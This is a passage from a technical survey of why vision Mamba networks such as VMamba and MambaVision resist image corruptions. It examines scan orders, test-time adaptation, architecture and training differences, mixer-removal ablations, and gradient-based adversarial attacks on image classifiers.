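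More arrangements don't always help. On ImageNet-C, accuracy rose from 54.4% with two arrangements to 55.6% with four and 56.1% with six, then fell to 55.5% with eight. Dastani and colleagues ran each experiment with a single random seed, so differences of half a point could be due to chance. The 2.7-point gain is easier to believe because the permutations also helped by 3.3 points on CIFAR10-C and 4.5 points on CIFAR100-C.

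Adaptation can also make a network worse on some corruptions. In a segmentation test on the Pascal VOC dataset, TRUST raised the average score over 15 corruptions from 39.8 to 45.4. But it lowered the score on three corruptions that the unadapted network had handled fairly well: fog (from 70.7 to 63.4), brightness changes (from 76.5 to 66.4), and JPEG compression (from 59.2 to 48.6).

The paper's appendix describes the VMamba network as "originally trained on ImageNet-C", which is the test set. If true, this would undermine the ImageNet-C results. It is probably a mistake for ImageNet, since the unadapted network's 31.3% accuracy on artistic renditions is close to the 32.1% that Malik and colleagues report for an ordinary VMamba-T.

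### Training with random scan orders

A network trained on many scan orders might depend less on any one of them, and perhaps less on where a corruption falls along the path. The few available experiments did not test this.

Kutscher and colleagues drew a new random order for every training batch, but only with Transformer-XL, a transformer that processes a sequence in segments and keeps a memory of earlier ones. It reached 39.1% on ImageNet, 15.3 points below the same network with its worst fixed order. Drawing a new random order for every batch can therefore make learning much harder, at least for that network over 100 epochs.

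MambaEye shows that a Mamba network can learn from random scan paths when its input includes how far the scan has moved between patches. Its clean accuracy is still low. In the paper's main comparison, the 21-million-parameter version reaches 72.2% on 224 × 224 images, while a 31-million-parameter VMamba reaches 82.5%. Training may account for part of the gap, because learning from a stronger network's predictions raised MambaEye's score from 70.6% to 74.1%.

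Random order did little harm in *Topology-aware Mamba for Crack Segmentation in Structures* (2024), which looks for cracks in photographs. The network read the patches along two random sequences and their reverses. Over three runs, its scores ranged from slightly below that of the ordinary row and column scan (80.9%) to above that of the paper's own snake scan (81.2%). The scores listed for the different scans are within about 0.3 points of each other, which could easily be chance, although the paper takes the variation between the random runs as proof that order matters.

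*RS-JEPA* (2026) changes the scan path more deliberately. It trains a Vim encoder without labels to match images of the same place from different sensors. The encoder reads part of an image along a randomly chosen path. The network must then predict the features of the hidden patches, including those the encoder produces along a second path, which RS-JEPA chooses so that its features differ most from those of the first. Each patch keeps its position embedding, so only the scan order changes, and the network can reliably predict only what doesn't depend on the path.

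This approach could plausibly improve robustness to corruption, since it discourages features that exist only because of the scan order. But it doesn't train the network to ignore noise or fog, because both readings use the same pixels.

The survey *Vision Mamba in Remote Sensing* (2025) lists stochastic layer-wise shuffle as a training method for vision Mamba models. There appear to be no published ImageNet-C results for networks trained with this method or with random scan paths. A useful test would be to train the same VMamba with fixed and with random paths, using identical data and augmentation, and compare the robustness gaps.

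## Is the scan itself responsible for the robustness?

No published experiment shows that the scan causes VMamba's robustness. VMamba also contains convolutions that Swin lacks, and ConvNeXt, which has no scan, is about as robust as VMamba. In the closest thing to a direct test, MambaVision relied heavily on its first Mamba mixer under noise, but the results for other corruptions were mixed.

### What else differs between the networks

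An ideal comparison would swap one token mixer for another and leave everything else alone. The published networks differ in several parts at once:

| | First layer | Convolution in each block | Gate | Feed-forward layers | Patch grids |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VMamba, original | separate 4 × 4 patches | 3 × 3 | yes | no | four |
| VMamba, revised | two overlapping 3 × 3 convolutions | 3 × 3 | no | yes | four |
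| Swin | separate 4 × 4 patches | none | no | yes | four |
| ConvNeXt | separate 4 × 4 patches | 7 × 7 | no | yes | four |
| Vim | separate 16 × 16 patches | short, along the sequence | yes | no | one |
| DeiT | separate 16 × 16 patches | none | no | yes | one |

VMamba doesn't need the overlapping first layer to beat Swin on ImageNet-C. The original version cuts the image into separate patches, as Swin does, and is almost certainly the version Du and colleagues tested. It doesn't need the gate either, since the revised version has none and kept its lead in the test by Malik and colleagues. The 3 × 3 convolution is harder to rule out, because both versions have it and Swin doesn't.

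*VMamba* reports how accuracy on clean images changed as Liu and colleagues revised the Tiny model. Four of the steps changed one part at a time:

| Change | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the gate | 82.24 | 82.17 |
| Add the 3 × 3 convolution | 82.17 | 82.31 |
| Shrink the state from 16 numbers per channel to 1 | 82.31 | 81.87 |
| Double the number of scanned channels | 81.87 | 82.49 |

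The convolution adds only 0.14 points, which could be chance, but it may matter more on corrupted images. Based on their maps of which pixels affect the output, Liu and colleagues write that it plays a critical role in making the network respond to the whole image. They didn't test these intermediate networks on ImageNet-C, where comparing the same four steps would have revealed a good deal about the source of the robustness.

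Comparing Vim with DeiT avoids differences in layout. In an appendix, Du and colleagues report corruption scores of 38.9 for Vim-S and 46.9 for Vim-T. If these are plain error rates, the robustness gaps are 19.4 points for Vim-S and 23.0 for Vim-T, compared with 21.0 for DeiT-S and 25.8 for DeiT-T. The scan could account for this modest advantage, but so could Vim's gate or short convolution.

How a network divides an image into patches also affects its corruption score, where lower is better. Overlapping patches reduce Vim-S's score from 38.9 to 37.5 and Vim-T's from 46.9 to 44.0, without any change to the scan. Most of that improvement also appears on clean images, where accuracy rises by 1.1 and 2.2 points, respectively.

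### Training recipes

The main networks have similar training recipes. All of them use label smoothing, which trains the network to be slightly less than fully confident in the correct category. Most also use Mixup, which blends two training images and their labels, and CutMix, which pastes part of one image into another.

| Network | Training on ImageNet |
|---|---|
| Swin | 300 epochs, 20 of them warm-up; batches of 1,024 images; learning rate 0.001; label smoothing 0.1 |
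| VMamba | Swin's settings, except for the rate at which training skips blocks at random and a running average of the weights |
| DeiT | 300 epochs with Mixup, CutMix, random erasing and other augmentation |
| ConvNeXt | 300 epochs with a recipe close to those of DeiT and Swin |
| MambaVision | label smoothing 0.1, Mixup at strength 0.8, CutMix at strength 1.0 |

VMamba's training recipe is so close to Swin's that training probably explains little of the difference in their robustness. However, Liu and colleagues say the settings they took from Swin are not the best ones for VMamba, and the running average of the weights could itself affect robustness. Training differences are a much bigger problem for comparisons with the plain ViTs, some of which were trained on extra data.

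Apparent properties of an architecture can come from its training recipe. MambaVision-T, for example, classifies 82% of clean images correctly, but its average confidence is only 61%. Tahmina Kousar and Tehseen Zia, in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, attribute this underconfidence to the combination of label smoothing, Mixup and CutMix. The same combination may also explain why Malik and colleagues found MambaVision poorly calibrated on ordinary photographs.

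Other training methods can change a scanning network's robustness considerably. In *Autoregressive Pretraining with Mamba in Vision*, networks that first learned to predict the next part of an image did better on unusual photographs and artistic renditions than Vim networks with ordinary supervised training:

| Accuracy (%) | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|
| Base, supervised | 27.5 | 46.0 |
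| Base, pretrained | 31.9 | 48.9 |
| Large, supervised | 27.9 | 44.7 |
| Large, pretrained | 41.4 | 52.1 |

The paper's text gives the Large model's gains as 2.6 to 7.4 points, but the model's gain on ImageNet-A is 13.5 points. The gains on artistic renditions are about as large as VMamba's lead over Swin. The pretrained and supervised networks may also differ in design, so training may not account for all of the improvement.

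*RNN as Linear Transformer* pretrained networks using self-attention, Mamba and linear attention with the same method, DINO. Linear attention needs less computation than self-attention because it avoids comparing every pair of patches. Self-attention reached the highest accuracy on ImageNet, followed by Mamba and linear attention. The paper suggests that networks with self-attention also generalise better to unfamiliar kinds of image, while Mamba remains competitive. This is some evidence against a special benefit from scanning, but the test images weren't corrupted.

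### Training without the SSM

Yu and Wang (2024), in *MambaOut*, removed the SSM before training. Their network and Mamba both use a block of the form

X′ = Norm(X),  Y = (Mix(X′W₁) ⊙ σ(X′W₂)) W₃ + X

where W₁, W₂ and W₃ are learned matrices, σ is an activation function and ⊙ multiplies matching entries. The second factor in the brackets is the gate. The two networks differ in the mixing step:

Mamba: Mix(Z) = SSM(σ(Conv(Z)))
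MambaOut: Mix(Z) = Conv(Z)

MambaOut differs from VMamba in more than the missing scan. Its convolution covers 7 × 7 positions instead of 3 × 3 and acts on only three-eighths of the channels in the mixing branch. MambaOut also starts with overlapping convolutions. It keeps the gate and has no separate feed-forward layers, so it resembles the original VMamba more than the revised one.

The next table compares clean results for the Tiny, Small and Base models. Yu and Wang use "VMambaV9" for a later version of VMamba with the revised block.

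| T / S / B | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Detection (AP) | Segmentation (mean intersection over union) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MambaOut | 82.7 / 84.1 / 84.2 | 45.1 / 47.4 / 47.4 | 47.4 / 49.5 / 49.6 |
| VMamba, original | 82.2 / 83.5 / 83.7 | 46.5 / 48.2 / 48.5 | 47.3 / 49.5 / 50.0 |
| VMambaV9 | 82.5 / 83.6 / 83.9 | 47.4 / 48.7 / 49.2 | 48.3 / 50.6 / 51.0 |

MambaOut classifies clean images slightly better than either version of VMamba. Yu and Wang conclude that classification doesn't need an SSM, but that detection and segmentation may benefit from one. The evidence is stronger for detection than for segmentation, where the original VMamba matches MambaOut at the two smaller sizes and VMambaV9's lead could come partly from its different block.

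Yu and Wang had predicted this pattern from sequence length. A transformer block with L patches and D features needs about 24D²L + 4DL² operations, so the term quadratic in L is larger when L exceeds 6D. For a small ViT with 384 features, that threshold is 2,304 patches. Classification uses 196 patches, while detection and segmentation use about 4,000, so they count only detection and segmentation as long-sequence tasks.

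That argument fits Vim better than VMamba. VMamba-T's first stage has only 96 features, and its 3,136 positions are well above its threshold of 576 even in classification. Yu and Wang's second argument, about the one-way flow of information within each scan, applies to both networks. When they imposed the same restriction on a vision transformer, its accuracy fell.

Yu and Wang didn't test MambaOut on ImageNet-C, and nobody else appears to have published its scores. The test would be informative because MambaOut's training recipe is also close to VMamba's, with 300 epochs and label smoothing of 0.1, though it used larger batches and a higher learning rate. If MambaOut matched VMamba on corrupted images too, the scan would be unnecessary for that level of robustness. ConvNeXt's results make this plausible. If MambaOut did much worse, the missing scan would be the most likely reason, although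 the different convolutions could also be the cause.

### Removing mixers from a trained MambaVision

A trained network can depend on a part it could have learned to do without. Kousar and Zia measured this dependence in all three sizes of MambaVision on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images.

To remove a mixer, they replaced its output x with a fixed average m, taken over 256 images and all patches. This adds a perturbation

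d = m − x

to the signal that the later layers receive. Accuracy might fall because those layers need the information in x. It might also fall because any change of that size disrupts them.

Kousar and Zia separated these effects by repeating the test with the values of d shuffled across channels. With two channels, for example, d = (3, −4) would become (−4, 3). Both have a length of 5, but only the first replaces the mixer's output with its average. If the real removal does more damage than the shuffled perturbation, the network was relying on what the mixer computed.

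Removing a single Mamba mixer from MambaVision-T lowered accuracy by 0.18 points on average, almost the same as the 0.19 points lost with the shuffled perturbations. The method can detect larger effects, since removing a layer's attention did up to 4.2 points more damage than shuffling in DeiT-S and up to 1.0 point more in Swin-T. But removing any one mixer from MambaVision does so little harm that the comparison could detect little. Relative to the total damage, the difference between removal and shuffling was about as large in MambaVision-T as in Swin-T.

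MambaVision-T loses 3.9 points when all six Mamba mixers are removed together, almost four times the sum of the losses from removing each one separately. It loses 1.8 points under a matching set of shuffled perturbations, so about 2.1 points of the loss depend on what the mixers compute. The Small and Base models lose 3.1 and 2.4 points when all their Mamba mixers are removed.

Attention appears to matter far more, since removing all six attention mixers from the Tiny model causes a 20.6-point drop. However, attention always comes after the Mamba mixers within a stage, so the test can't show whether the network depends more on attention itself or on whatever occupies those later positions.

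Even the 3.9 points aren't all due to the scan, because each Mamba mixer also has a branch without one. Kousar and Zia removed the two branches separately, one mixer at a time. Removing the scan branch led to a loss of at most 0.22 points, and removing the other branch led to a loss of at most 0.21. The scan branch mattered more in the first three mixers, but Kousar and Zia couldn't distinguish the two branches' effects in the other three.

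### How much depends on selection?

Kousar and Zia also kept the scan running but fixed Δ, B and C, the quantities that normally depend on the image. In one version, they used a single average for all images and patches. In the other, they used a separate average for each position, so the parameters could still vary across the grid but no longer responded to the image. The table shows the accuracy that MambaVision-T lost when they did this in all six mixers:

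| Fixed parameters | One average (points lost) | An average for each position (points lost) |
|---|---|---|
| Δ, B and C | 1.14 | 0.79 |
| Δ | 0.54 | 0.15 |
| B | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| C | 0.22 | 0.20 |

The loss of 0.79 points is 20% of the 3.9 points that the Mamba mixers contribute. The corresponding losses are about 1.0 points (32%) for the Small model and 0.7 points (28%) for Base. Most of the Mamba mixers' contribution to clean accuracy therefore doesn't require selection.

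Δ behaves much like a fixed schedule, since using its average at each position recovers most of what it contributes. B and C lose about as much with either kind of average, so their value lies mostly in responding to the image. Kousar and Zia conclude that selection works mainly through B and C. This is reasonable, but the evidence that they differ from Δ is not strong, because the intervals overlap. With position averages, the 95% intervals for the share of the Mamba contribution are 0.9% to 6.9% for Δ, 3.5% to 9.4% for B and 2.1% to 8.3% for C.

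Kousar and Zia applied the same method to a Mamba language model that had to repeat a random sequence, which requires selection. The model predicted 19% of the repeated tokens correctly, and fixing either B or C cut this to zero, so the small effect isn't simply a failure of the method.

Kousar and Zia also built the long convolution that each scan becomes when its parameters are fixed, and it gave the same predictions as the fixed scan on every image. Shortening the convolution to the current patch and the 31 before it reduced performance by another 1.4 to 1.6 points, so the network uses information from patches further back.

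Most of the scan's mixing is nevertheless local. In the third stage, a Mamba mixer gathers information over an average distance of 1.9 to 3.4 patches, compared with 6.1 to 7.3 for attention. The scan also reaches two to four times as far horizontally as vertically, as expected from a single row-by-row scan. In these respects it is more like a horizontally elongated convolution than like attention, which makes it less surprising that ConvNeXt and MambaOut do well without a scan.

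These results are for clean images. Kousar and Zia don't report results for corrupted images with the parameters fixed, which would be the more relevant test. TRUST showed that adapting the SSM parameters can improve VMamba's accuracy on corrupted images, but that doesn't show that selection made the network robust before adaptation.

### The same removal test on corrupted images

Kousar and Zia repeated the single-mixer test on four types of corruption from ImageNet-C, at severity 3. They used 10,000 images and ten shuffles for each mixer in MambaVision-T. The table shows the difference in damage, in percentage points, between removing the mixer and applying a shuffled perturbation of the same size. Positive numbers mean that removing the mixer did more damage, and asterisks mark statistically significant differences.

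| Mixer | Low contrast | JPEG compression | Gaussian noise | Defocus blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stage 3, first Mamba | −0.14 | −0.75* | +4.07* | −1.11* |
| Stage 3, second Mamba | −0.09 | +0.05 | +0.32 | +0.49* |
| Stage 3, third Mamba | −0.14 | +0.12 | +0.81* | +0.12 |
| Stage 3, fourth Mamba | +0.06 | −0.04 | +0.87* | −0.24 |
| Stage 3, first attention | −0.21 | −1.53* | −4.02* | −0.99* |
| Stage 3, second attention | +0.18 | −0.93* | −0.09 | −0.97* |
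| Stage 4, first attention | −0.04 | +0.54* | +0.25 | +0.54* |

The five mixers not listed had no significant differences.

Under Gaussian noise, removing any one of three early Mamba mixers does more damage than a shuffled perturbation of equal size. The difference is large only for the first mixer, which receives the output of the two convolutional stages. This is the best available sign that a Mamba mixer helps a network cope with corruption. Under JPEG compression or blur, however, removing that first mixer does less damage than the shuffled perturbation, and under low contrast no difference is significant.

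It also has to fit with MambaVision's poor overall performance on noise. The first Mamba mixer may help in a network that handles noise badly for other reasons. Since the test removes the whole mixer, the benefit could also come from the branch without a scan.

A negative number doesn't mean that a mixer makes the network less robust. Both perturbations may lower accuracy, with the shuffled one simply lowering it more. One possible reason is that Kousar and Zia used averages from clean images. If noise shifts a mixer's average output from m to m′, the perturbation on a noisy image is

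m − x = (m − m′) + (m′ − x)

The first part moves the output back towards its normal average, which could undo some of the corruption. Shuffling applies that correction to the wrong channels, where it is more likely to do harm. This might explain the −4.02 for the first attention mixer, though the experiment doesn't test this explanation.

The choice of average can affect the result. When Kousar and Zia enlarged clean images to 384 × 384 pixels and recalculated the averages at that size, real removals did 0.23 points more damage than shuffled perturbations. The difference vanished when they used the averages from 224 × 224 images instead. Using averages from corrupted images might therefore change the results in the table above.

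The study covers one family of networks, with one trained network per size, and the corruption test covers only the smallest network. VMamba scans in every block and has no attention to compensate for a missing scan, so it could depend on its scans much more than MambaVision does.

### What an attacker can exploit

Du and colleagues studied the same parameters in VMamba by hiding one parameter's gradient at a time from an attacker. The attack took five steps and could change each pixel value by at most 1/255.

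| Accuracy under attack (%) | All gradients | Without B | Without C | Without Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VMamba-T | 28.3 | 32.7 | 29.6 | 31.9 |
| VMamba-S | 34.5 | 45.6 | 34.2 | 27.8 |
| VMamba-B | 33.8 | 41.8 | 42.9 | 23.2 |
| VMamba-B* | 34.7 | 42.6 | 42.4 | 25.5 |

B's gradient helps the attack at every model size, while C's gradient helps substantially only in the two Base networks. Du and colleagues conclude that B and C are the main source of VMamba's vulnerability, and they suggest regularising both during training so that the output depends less on them.

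This seems to agree with Kousar and Zia, who also identify B and C as important, but they asked whether the network uses these parameters to classify clean images, while Du and colleagues asked whether an attacker can use them to cause mistakes. Both could be true simply because B and C control what enters and leaves the hidden state, and a parameter that matters for correct answers is an obvious target. Weakening B and C might then make the network less accurate as well as harder to attack.

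Neither finding shows how B and C respond to noise or fog, which don't target the network's weakest direction as an attack does. Corruption also changes the image by far more than 1 part in 255. A parameter could therefore be easy to exploit and still cause few errors under noise or fog.

Robustness to attack is a poor predictor of robustness to corruption in Du and colleagues' results, where VMamba-B beats DeiT-B by 12.2 points under attack but by only one point on ImageNet-C.
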